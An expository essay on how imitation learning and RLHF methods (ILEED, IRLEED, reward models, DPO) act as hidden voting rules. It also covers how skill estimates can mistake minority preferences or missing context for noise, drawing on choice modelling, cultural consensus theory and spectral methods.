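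ILEED with one score per person also adds up points. Each demonstrator's recordings give every possible policy points equal to the logarithm of the recordings' probability under that policy, using the score that fits that person best. The policy with the most points wins, so ILEED is literally a voting rule. Cloning is one too, since a robot that goes left 70% of the time and right 30% behaves as if it picked one of the ten drivers at random on every run and copied that driver.

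Finding a noise model that explains people's votes doesn't show that they share a target, because a model invented afterwards can justify any result. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if votes need not be independent, every voting rule gives the best estimate under some noise model. The model only has to give zero probability to any set of votes that would lead the rule to the wrong outcome.

Whether the calculation measures skill or only counts votes depends on what the drivers are trying to do. If all ten only want to get past safely, and tests showed that passing on the right causes more collisions, the three who pass on the right could agree that they had been making a mistake. If one of the three had been asked to keep the left side clear for pedestrians, the same tests would not show that this driver was mistaken. The recordings and scores could be identical in both cases.

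### The voting rule inside preference learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method of training language models, contains a hidden vote of this kind. Annotators choose one response from each pair they are shown, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices by giving each response a score. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Developers usually fit the reward model by applying the noisy-choice formula to all the annotators' choices together, as if one person had made them.

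Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what these scores mean when choices depend on hidden context, which is anything the model does not see, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they followed, and random lapses of judgment. They prove that the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting method that here scores each response by its average chance of being chosen over the others.

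Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, which runs like this:

1. At the best fit, changing a response's score slightly cannot improve the predictions. This happens only when the response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
2. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate.
3. The order of the scores must therefore be the order of the actual win rates.

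The proof assumes unlimited data on all pairs of responses and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. Real reward models only approximate this.

A Borda count can overrule a majority, for example when six of ten annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
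| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most annotators rank A first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors responses that many people find acceptable, and mention the criticism that this can reward bland responses. The Borda count thus gives the minority's preferences more weight here than a plain majority vote would.

However, B wins only because C is on the list. Everyone ranks C just below B, as they might rank a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A beats B by six to four. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. The number of paraphrases in the data affects the result in the same way as the unused horn did in the example of the drivers.

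A routine data-cleaning step can also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often replace the labels on each pair with the majority's label before training, treating the remaining disagreement as noise. In the example, A then wins both of its contests and comes first. This step changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that no model of independent, identically distributed noise can justify Copeland's rule. Under such a model, if two sets of votes each point to the same correct outcome, the combined set must too, and Copeland's rule can violate this. Developers who use majority labels to remove noise may therefore end up with a rule that no such model supports.

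Data collection and training also affect whether a skill estimate works as a majority vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, and researchers often describe it as a form of Borda voting. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) confirms that DPO produces the same ranking as Borda when every annotator ranks all the responses and the original model assigns them equal probability. But it also shows that DPO breaks two rules that the standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies, both about how results should change when voters join.

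Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem applies equally to careless annotators and annotators with different values, since both are hidden context, but the resulting ranking may be good in one case and bad in another. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value, so pooling has removed noise.

A majority vote can go wrong when the hidden context is a real difference between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each lose one unit of value from seeing this information, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons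 favor answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

A better method of fitting the scores cannot fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to recover average values. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could let a few extreme people decide the outcome.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. Annotators had labeled half of a public dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, and the one trained on the helpfulness labels did so for 52.4%. For a model trained on both, the rate was 25.1%.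 That rate came from pooling two sets of labels with different targets, and nobody had decided it was acceptable.

### Whether the majority should decide

A defender of these methods could reply that when people want different things and the robot can do only one of them, the larger group has a reasonable claim to decide. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives two justifications for simple majority between two options. One is that the majority's choice is the best estimate of the truth when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The other is that only simple majority satisfies a certain set of desirable properties, which applies even when there is no true answer.

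The reply is right in some cases. Fifty robots in a warehouse will collide less often if they all pass on the same side, even if neither side is better. The owner could ask the drivers to vote and program every robot to follow the result. If the left won, the three drivers who prefer the right would have lost a fair vote, and nobody would conclude that they drive worse than the others.

A skill estimate does not give them that. The ten drivers believed they were showing a robot how to get past an obstacle and did not know their recordings would be counted as votes. Halpern and colleagues similarly object that reward models settle trade-offs between people's values in a way that is hidden.

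ILEED also weights the votes unequally, in ways that few people would choose openly. It gives more weight to people whose choices vary less and to people who record more data, and the outcome can depend on whether the robot has a horn. An organization could knowingly adopt such a rule, but it would have to explain why three drivers who always go right should outweigh seven who usually go left.

A low skill score can also reduce someone's influence on questions where they share the majority's target, whereas people who lose an election still have a full vote in the next one. Suppose an annotator shares the majority's target on half the questions and answers 90% of those correctly. On the other half, they have a different target and agree with the majority only 10% of the time. Their overall agreement is 50%, so their log-odds weight is zero and they have no influence on any question. On the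 questions with a shared target, their weight should be 2.20.

Choosing a rule openly would address these problems, but *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that designers have to trade off several properties. They may want a rule under which an option that beats every other by majority wins, adding near-copies of an option doesn't affect the result, and people gain nothing by voting strategically. Some rules produce a mixture of behaviors instead of one winner. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose among options at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture would beat them on average. These protect against arbitrary choices when majority preferences form a cycle, but with seven drivers for the left and three for the right, a maximal lottery chooses left every time.

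If the three should have influence in proportion to their numbers, the designer needs a different rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning models in proportion to the population, and points out that without a penalty for changing the original model, standard RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda count. Behavioral cloning is already proportional if the policy can represent both routes, but in the warehouse it would cause collisions.

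An openly chosen rule also gives people a reason to change their behavior. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can sometimes gain influence under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. ILEED would reward drivers for driving more predictably than they normally do. If the seven who go left on 75% of their runs knew how the scores worked, they could win by going left every time, and the robot would no longer learn from how they normally drive.

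## How complex preferences come to look like random choice

ILEED gives more weight to demonstrators whose actions are predictable, but how predictable someone looks depends on what the learner's model includes. A person who always chooses what suits them can look erratic if the reason for their choices is missing from the data. For example, the driver goes right whenever the robot is carrying something fragile, because the floor on the left is uneven. If the data doesn't record what the robot is carrying, these choices can look random.

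### A circumstance missing from the data

Suppose this driver carries something fragile on 30% of runs, and goes right on those runs and left on the others. The recordings leave out the load, so they show only that the driver goes left 70% of the time. The calculations below are original and apply the published formulas to this invented driver.

If the inferred consensus is always to go left and there are two actions, ILEED's score solves

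ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.7

so ρ is 0.4. This treats the driver as someone who picks a side blindly on 60% of runs. In the noisy-choice formula, the estimate of β times the value difference is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A driver who goes left 95% of the time gets 2.94.

Other drivers might follow exactly the same rule but carry fragile loads more or less often.

| Runs with a fragile load | Runs on the left | ILEED's ρ | β × value difference |
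|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.9 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

These drivers never make mistakes. Their scores differ only because their loads differ, so a dispatcher could lower a driver's skill estimate by sending them more glassware. Collecting more recordings would only narrow the learner's estimate around the wrong score.

Adding the load to the data fixes the problem only if it is recorded accurately. Suppose a camera classifies the load and is wrong on 10% of runs. The driver appears to take the better side 90% of the time, and the estimate is 2.20, although the camera made all the errors. The CWS index and the budget test used by Choi and colleagues have a similar weakness. Both detect contradictions between choices that the researcher treats as comparable, so a change in an unrecorded circumstance can look like inconsistency.

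### Weak preferences and imprecise choices

Even when nothing is missing, a low score can come from choosing imprecisely or from caring little about the outcome. Choices alone cannot show which, because the noisy-choice formula contains only the product of β and the value difference.

Two more drivers go left 70% of the time. The first thinks the left is better by 0.85 units and has a β of 1. The second thinks it is better by 8.5 units and has a β of 0.1. Their recordings look the same, even though the first driver hardly minds which side they take and the second keeps getting something important wrong. By going right on 30% of runs, the first driver loses an average of 0.26 units per run and the second loses 2.55.

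Choices that involve several features reveal somewhat more. If someone chooses between routes that differ in travel time and price, their choices show how much they would pay to save an hour, because β multiplies both weights and cancels out of the ratio. The overall size of the weights still can't be separated from β.

Researchers who model consumer choice have argued about this ambiguity for years, under the name "scale heterogeneity". *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) compared models on ten datasets, which covered choices about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Models that let precision vary between people did better in all ten, by two standard criteria, than the usual model, which lets only tastes vary. In one dataset, on genetic testing, the paper estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of precision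 had all their weights scaled up by 57% and a person at the 10th percentile had them scaled down by 46%, which is almost a threefold difference.

In the pizza data, 328 participants each made 32 choices between two delivery services. Fiebig and colleagues sorted the participants by how well the usual model fitted them. Among the 109 it fitted best, 22 always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients, regardless of what else the services offered. Among the worst-fitted third, treating each choice as a coin flip generally predicted choices better than the model did. A separate model for this group gave very small weights to the listed attributes, and Fiebig and colleagues describe the group's behavior as highly random.

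People who decide by something that is not on the list would also get small weights for every attribute on it. But Fiebig and colleagues have a good reason to think that some of the randomness is real. They write that in experiments with repeated choices, some people choose A over B and later choose B over A, even though the only change is that A has improved. No fixed preference over the listed attributes can explain this reversal.

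They also concede that the data cannot distinguish differences in precision from differences in taste that scale all of a person's weights together. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, conclude from this that attempts to separate the two are misguided. They used 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who picked between pairs of routes that differed in time and cost. The table compares three of their models by log-likelihood, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

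| What varies between people | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to time and to cost, independently | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| The same, plus precision | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Sensitivity to time and to cost, which may be correlated | 5 | −9,326.7 |

Adding precision improved the fit by 136 points, but the last model fits equally well without a separate term for precision. The improvement is therefore not strong evidence that some people choose more precisely than others. Higher precision makes a person respond more to both time and cost, so if precision varies, people who are sensitive to one will tend to be sensitive to the other. A model that allows for correlated tastes can reproduce this pattern without a separate precision term. In other versions of the comparison, a model with precision did fit better, but Hess and Rose point out that it also allowed tastes to follow a more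 flexible distribution, which could account for the gain.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, agree that the usual model already allows for differences in precision if tastes can be correlated. They describe Fiebig and colleagues' model as a restricted form of it.

Hess and Rose are right on the statistical point. They argue that the fit of such a model cannot show how much of the variation is due to care, though they do not deny that some people choose more carefully than others. They suggest looking for measurable causes of the differences or using another source of information about each person. The ten datasets still show that some people's choices respond much less than others' to the attributes researchers listed. A low β for a demonstrator means the same thing, and calling it low skill requires a further assumption about why the demonstrator's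 choices respond less.

### When the robot lacks a feature

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, treated a low β as a possible sign that the model was wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: how efficient the movement was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how well it avoided the laptop. The model assumed that

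P(path) proportional to exp(−β × cost of path)

where the cost is a weighted sum of the three features. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights so that they could compare values of β. They then considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and calculated how probable each combination was after a demonstration.

They first tried simulated demonstrations. When the path was the best one for keeping the cup close to the table, the most probable combination had the right weights and the highest β. The robot's features did not include distance from the person's body. When the path was the best one for keeping the cup away from the body, the probability was spread over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of β, so a perfect demonstrator got the same score as someone moving the arm at random.

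Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to demonstrate protecting the laptop, and 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced a high β with the right weights. One good demonstration alone gave a β of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1 because two people had brought the cup too close to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the estimates again fell to the lowest values of β, and no set of weights stood out.

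Two further tests show that β can mislead. In one, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but they were in a different position, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a path, the robot estimated a high β and inferred that the person strongly wanted to protect the laptop. A missing feature therefore doesn't always lower β. If it is correlated with a feature the robot has, the robot can become confident about the wrong preference.

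In the other test, the robot did have the right feature. People had to keep the cup close to the table. The best path according to the formula drops straight to the table and stays just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural. Their demonstrations therefore counted as noisy under the model, although the 12 together were enough to identify the right weights. The formula poorly described what people meant by "close to the table" in this case, which lowered their scores.

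Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Here the estimate of β depends on how much effort the push wasted:

β = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − least effort that would have the same effect))

The effect is the change in the features the robot knows about, k is the number of directions in which a push can act, and λ is a constant that sets how much effort matters. Suppose the robot knows only about distance from the table. Someone who pushes the arm straight down changes that distance efficiently and gets a high β. Someone who twists the cup upright may also move it slightly closer to the table, but a small downward push would have changed the distance just as much, so the twist looks wasteful and β is low. In a test with another 12 people, β was significantly higher for corrections that involved a feature the robot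 knew about.

The researchers then used this estimate to decide how much the robot should learn from each push. In a study with 12 participants, they compared this method with a standard one that keeps β fixed and takes every push at face value. The new method brought the robot's final behavior significantly closer to the target when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, but made no significant difference when the robot had the feature. With the new method, participants also reported less of what the researchers call unintended learning, such as the robot changing parts of the task that were already right.

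In a skill estimate, a low β would count against the person. Bobu and colleagues instead call β "situational confidence" and use it to measure how well the robot's model can explain what the person did. When β is low under every set of weights, they suggest that a robot working with someone could stop and ask what the person meant, and that a robot that gets occasional corrections could ignore the ones it can't explain.

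Ignoring them keeps the robot from learning something false, but the person who wants the cup upright still doesn't get what they asked for. In a dataset of recordings, where nobody is there to answer questions, ignoring the input has the same effect as a low skill score. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people make errors. They add that a model with many features is more likely to fit a single demonstration, even if the explanation is wrong, so detecting the problem takes more data with greater variety.

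### A separate reward for each demonstrator

Another response to low scores is to let each demonstrator want something slightly different. Beliaev and Pedarsani do this in a method called IRLEED. It learns a reward that everyone shares and adds a personal deviation for each demonstrator:

reward for demonstrator i = shared reward + deviation i

P(action) proportional to exp(βᵢ × long-run value of the action under that reward)

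The long-run value includes the rewards later steps are likely to bring. ILEED is the special case that has no deviations and does not account for how one action affects the next situation.

Training compares what each demonstrator did with what the model predicts for them. In a maze, for instance, the comparison might be how often they visit each square. Call this difference, actual minus predicted, the gap. Each round of training makes three changes:

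- The shared reward moves by the sum of all the demonstrators' gaps, each multiplied by that demonstrator's β.
- Each deviation moves by its own demonstrator's gap, multiplied by β.
- Each β goes up if the demonstrator earned more than the model predicted, measured by their own estimated reward, and down if they earned less.

IRLEED improves on ILEED for the three drivers who pass the obstacle on the right. ILEED gives them a score of zero, whereas IRLEED can give them the same β as the other seven drivers and a deviation that favors the right.

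Beliaev and Pedarsani tested the method with simulated demonstrators who varied in precision and accuracy, meaning how close their own reward was to the true one. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they compared IRLEED with ILEED and with IQ, a standard method that also learns a reward but treats all demonstrators alike. All three methods learned only from recordings. A score of 1 in the table means the trained program did as well as the best demonstrator.

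| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise and inaccurate | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Imprecise but accurate | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Precise but inaccurate | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Precise and accurate | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The precise but inaccurate demonstrators most resemble people with consistent preferences of their own. ILEED did worse than the best of these demonstrators, and IRLEED did better. In simulated mazes, IRLEED's policies improved on those of a standard method by 30.3% on average.

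Another test used recordings of people playing the arcade game Qbert. Adding these to recordings of a trained program raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336, while IQ's score rose only from 8,092 to 8,182. But the human recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colors and timing from the simulated game. The test therefore shows that IRLEED can handle data with these differences, but not that it can handle people who want different things.

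The weak point is the shared reward, because the recordings can show what each driver rewards, up to scale, but not which part of it is shared. A demonstrator's predicted behavior depends only on βᵢ × (shared reward + deviation i). Any shared reward, even one that favors hitting the obstacle, therefore gives the same predictions if each driver's deviation is adjusted to offset it. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only best fit, and that nothing in the fit itself prevents a shared reward of zero with a completely separate reward for each person.

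Their remedy is to penalize large deviations. For the ten drivers, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that everyone keeps to their usual side 95% of the time and every β is 1. The seven then value the left 2.94 units above the right, and the three value it 2.94 units below. If the deviations must reproduce this behavior with the smallest possible sum of squares, the shared reward is the average:

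0.7 × 2.94 − 0.3 × 2.94 = 1.18

It favors the left. The seven have deviations of 1.77, and the three have deviations of −4.12. A robot that always takes the better side according to the shared reward will never go right. (The scale also has to be fixed somehow. Otherwise, making every reward tiny and every β huge would shrink the penalty to almost nothing without changing any prediction.)

So the three drivers now count as inaccurate rather than imprecise, because Beliaev and Pedarsani chose to interpret a deviation as an error in estimating the true reward. That interpretation fits their mazes, where they drew each deviation at random around zero, so the errors tended to cancel and the average was a good estimate of the true reward. It doesn't fit people who have different targets, because the average may be a target that none of them has. MSRD, the method that learns one reward per strategy,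 uses almost the same sum of a shared and a separate reward, but its researchers chose to treat the separate part as a legitimate style.

IRLEED also doesn't help model the driver with the fragile loads. A deviation can depend only on what the recordings contain, which is an obstacle and a driver who goes left 70% of the time. A larger deviation or a larger β would worsen the model's predictions for this driver.

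### Choosing to be inconsistent

In all of these examples, a complete record would show that the person always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. But some people deliberately vary their choices even when the circumstances are the same. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked people to choose between the same lotteries several times. Sometimes the repetitions were far apart, with other questions in between and no warning. At other times, the same question came three times in a row, and participants knew in advance that it would. One randomly chosen round determined the payment.

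In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did so when they knew they were answering the same question three times in a row. Forgetting, a change of mood or a slip could explain the first result, but less easily the second. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did this at least once. Agranov and Ortoleva asked people afterwards why they had varied their answers to the consecutive questions, and 79% said it was deliberate, usually mentioning hedging or diversification.

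Hedging can make sense when someone is unsure how to judge the options. Suppose one option is worth 10 by one standard and 2 by another, and the other option is worth 2 and 10. A cautious person who judges every plan by its worse score gives each option a 2. A coin flip between them is worth 6 on average by either standard, so the person prefers it. This is a simplified version of a model that Agranov and Ortoleva use to explain their results. Fitting the noisy-choice formula to this person's choices would give a β of zero if the two options had different values in the formula, even though the person is carrying out the plan they think is best.

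People randomized almost only on hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. Someone choosing blindly would have randomized just as often on easy ones. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by ten and asked a single question three times, half of the participants still varied their answers. So did 34% on a question about when to receive money and 42% on one about how to divide it among people.

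This interpretation assumes that people's preferences do not change between one question and the next. Agranov and Ortoleva state this assumption, and say that their data don't rule out preferences that shift even between consecutive questions. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they add that people spent a long time on the first of the consecutive questions and almost none on the rest, as if they had made a plan and were carrying it out. They also describe a study of German university admissions, where applicants submitted several rankings of universities at once and only one, picked at random, counted. About 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other without any strategic reason. They accept that changing preferences and mistakes also cause some inconsistency.

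Demonstrators can have reasons to vary their choices. One might strictly alternate between left and right so that the floor wears evenly, or so that the robot sees both routes. Each choice would then be completely predictable from the previous run, but a model that uses only the current situation would estimate the demonstrator's β as zero.

Preferences can also depend on which options are available. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) gives the example of a dinner guest who is offered fruit. The guest politely takes nothing if only one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple if there are two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. The guest's reasoning is still sound, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Sen argues that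 we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or values.

The noisy-choice formula fails here because it gives an apple the same value in both baskets. If the guest faces each basket equally often, the formula's best fit values an apple slightly below taking nothing, and gives each of the guest's actual decisions a probability of only 59%. Anyone who knew the guest's manners would predict both decisions correctly. A robot driver could behave similarly, leaving a passage free for pedestrians when it is the only one open and using it when there is another.

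Unlike the choices in these examples, many inconsistent choices seem to be mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) provide evidence for this in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, and gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had said they wanted to follow, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider. Many people changed their choices to fit the rule.

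The original choices were mistakes by those people's own standards, so a method that discounts such choices is removing noise. This doesn't contradict the experiments on deliberate randomization, because a person can hedge on purpose when two lotteries are hard to compare and still see it as a mistake to have ranked three others in a circle. But imagining a hidden reason for a low β isn't enough to explain it away, since many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment corrected their choices when they could have stood by them.

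## Telling a minority from poor performers by behavior alone

People who share a minority strategy agree with one another, while careless people disagree with one another as well as with the majority. A single skill score leaves out this difference, so it helps to look at who agrees with whom in the recordings, as well as how closely each person matches the group.

Suppose the ten drivers all steer past the same 200 obstacles. The seven in the majority prefer the same side at each obstacle and take it 95% of the time. Each of the other three agrees with any given majority driver at about 70% of the obstacles. This could happen if the three prefer the same sides as the majority but manage to take them only 72.5% of the time. It could also happen if they take their preferred side 95% of the time but prefer the opposite side from the majority at 50 obstacles.

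| How often two drivers make the same choice | If the three are poor drivers | If the three share a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the seven | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| One of the seven and one of the three | 70% | 70% |
| Two of the three | 60% | 90.5% |

The three agree with the majority 70% of the time in both cases. They agree with each other 60% of the time in one case and 90.5% in the other. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large across 200 obstacles.

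### Testing for a single shared culture

Anthropologists faced a version of this problem long before roboticists. A fieldworker who asks villagers about local plants or illnesses has no answer key and doesn't know which villagers are well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed cultural consensus theory, which estimates the answers and each person's knowledge together, as Dawid and Skene's model does. The method also includes a test of whether the people share one set of answers.

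The theory gives each person a competence D, the share of questions to which they know their culture's answer. On the rest, they guess among L options. Two people give the same answer with probability

chance of a match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

The first term is the chance that both know the answer. In all other cases at least one of them is guessing, and they match one time in L. Solving for the product gives

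DᵢDⱼ = (L × chance of a match − 1)/(L − 1)

With two options, the product of two drivers' competences is twice their match rate minus one. The seven majority drivers match each other 90.5% of the time, so the product is 0.81 and each has a competence of 0.9.

A group of three is enough to solve for each member's competence. If the products for the three pairs are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, the person in the first two pairs has a competence of √(0.32 × 0.16/0.08) = 0.8, and the other two have 0.4 and 0.2. With more than three people, there are more pairs than unknowns, so there may be no single list of competences that fits every product. The test checks for this, because if everyone shares one set of answers, a single list should reproduce all the products, apart from chance variation.

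To check this, Romney and colleagues use factor analysis, which breaks the table into separate patterns and gives each an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. They require the largest eigenvalue to be several times the second largest, and everyone's competence to be positive. Researchers often treat a ratio of about three to one as the minimum.

Romney and colleagues first tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71. Competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from it.

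Romney and colleagues then studied beliefs about 27 diseases in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people sorted the diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so the data passed the test easily. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores, so the data failed. Two schools of thought could have produced this result, but the 12 people without negative scores also failed the test when the researchers analyzed them separately. They concluded that these informants had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

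The second analysis is worth copying because a failed test shows only that a single set of answers doesn't fit everyone. There may be several groups or none. A real group should pass the test when its members are analyzed separately from everyone else.

Asking the same questions again can also help distinguish a minority from poor performers. Romney and colleagues describe a study in which James Boster walked people through gardens and asked them to name varieties of manioc, a root crop. The people who agreed most with others also agreed most with themselves when he tested them again. In a domain with one set of answers, then, agreement and consistency tend to rise together. But members of a minority with its own answers would repeat themselves reliably and still disagree with most other people.

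### A minority that passes the test

Data that include a minority can still pass the test. If the three drivers share a strategy and differ from the majority at 50 obstacles, the best-fitting competences are 0.88 for each of the seven and 0.56 for each of the three. All the scores are positive and the first eigenvalue is about 5.5 times the second, so the data pass easily. The three look like people who know only 56% of the answers, although they follow their own strategy as reliably as the seven follow theirs. The data would fail the test if the three opposed the majority at more than half of the obstacles, because their scores would then be negative. Most minorities among people doing the same task probably agree with the majority on most things, which makes them harder to detect.

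Royce Anders and William Batchelder extended the theory in 2012 to allow for several sets of answers. The extended model infers each subgroup's answers and members, so unlike NUTMEG it does not need the groups as input. If it were fitted with two sets of answers, it would give all ten drivers a competence of 0.9. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) adapted the approach to answers on a continuous scale, and *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) adapted it to ordered categories. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) explains that in subjects such as how people perceive leaders, the consensus defines what is true, so groups with incompatible consensuses can each have their own truth.

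### Cartels

Statisticians reached a similar test from another direction. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, wanted to rank advisers or computer programs that answer yes-or-no questions when nobody knows the right answers. They worked with covariance, which measures how far two predictors' answers rise and fall together. If the predictors err independently,

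covariance of i and j = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

Here π is the average of a predictor's accuracy on questions whose true answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose true answer is no. The number b is the share of questions whose true answer is yes minus the share whose true answer is no, and it affects every pair equally. The quantity 2π − 1 plays the same role as competence in the anthropologists' formula, since it is 0.9 for someone who is right 95% of the time and zero for someone who guesses. As before, one number per predictor should explain the whole table.

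That list is the table's leading eigenvector, and Parisi and colleagues use it to weight the predictors' votes. They call the result the Spectral Meta-Learner (SML). As with Dawid and Skene's model, the reversed solution fits equally well, so they choose the sign by assuming, for example, that most predictors do better than chance.

Parisi and colleagues also asked what happens if some of the predictors form a "cartel", a group that secretly aims at a different set of answers. The table then contains two patterns, so one list of numbers is no longer enough to describe it. They conjecture that each further independent cartel adds another pattern.

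The simplest case is a cartel whose answers are unrelated to the truth, as if the three drivers preferred the opposite side from the majority at exactly half of the obstacles. Each group then has its own pattern, with an eigenvalue equal to the same factor of 1 − b² times the sum of (2 × accuracy − 1)² over the group's members, where accuracy is how often a member hits the group's own target. SML takes its weights from the group with the larger eigenvalue and ignores the other group.

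The smaller group can have the larger eigenvalue. If the seven take their preferred side 75% of the time and the three take theirs 95% of the time, the seven's eigenvalue is 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 and the three's is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. SML then gives all its weight to the three. ILEED's weighted vote favors small, consistent groups in the same way.

A weight of zero is also ambiguous, because someone who answers at random gets zero and so does a perfectly consistent member of a cartel like this one. Telling them apart requires looking at the second pattern, where the cartel's members have large values and the random person still has zero.

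Parisi and colleagues tested SML in simulations with 100 predictors of varied accuracy, some of them worse than chance. When a cartel made up 20% of the predictors, SML was still nearly perfect, while a plain majority vote was far less accurate. Every method failed once the cartel was too large.

A second pattern is weak evidence of a second target, because predictors that all aim at the truth can also fail the test for a single pattern. Parisi and colleagues ran 33 machine-learning programs, none of which belonged to a cartel, on 17 real datasets. On the datasets where many of the programs did poorly, the first two patterns accounted for an average of 51.4% and 15.0% of the variation. They note that this resembles the results from tables with cartels in them. On other datasets, many programs made identical errors because some cases were tightly clustered and others isolated.

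### From cartel to minority viewpoint

Parisi and colleagues wanted to protect the answer from conspirators. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) use the same mathematics but redefine a cartel as a minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's, perhaps because its members have different goals. Their system trains simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short clips of the robots moving. SML combines everyone's choices into one label for each pair. They assume that a majority of the crowd, for instance 51%, judges the clips by the same underlying reward.

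Chhan and colleagues first simulated crowds whose users shared one goal but differed in reliability, with most users wrong on 15% to 40% of the pairs. SML's labels were more accurate than a plain majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. SML improved accuracy here by removing noise, and it helped most when reliability varied widely between users.

Then the researchers gave the users different goals. Of 15 simulated users, 11 preferred clips in which a simulated one-legged hopping robot moved forward faster, and four preferred clips in which it jumped higher. The researchers trained the robot on an equal mix of the two goals, and paused twice to record 100 runs and have the users compare 100 pairs of them.

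After 25,000 training steps, SML's weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero. At that stage, the hopper tended to jump slightly lower in runs where it moved forward faster, so the users often had to choose between speed and height. After 100,000 steps, the weights no longer separated the groups. The hopper had learned to move fast and jump high, so runs that were better by one standard were usually better by the other, and the users had little reason to disagree.

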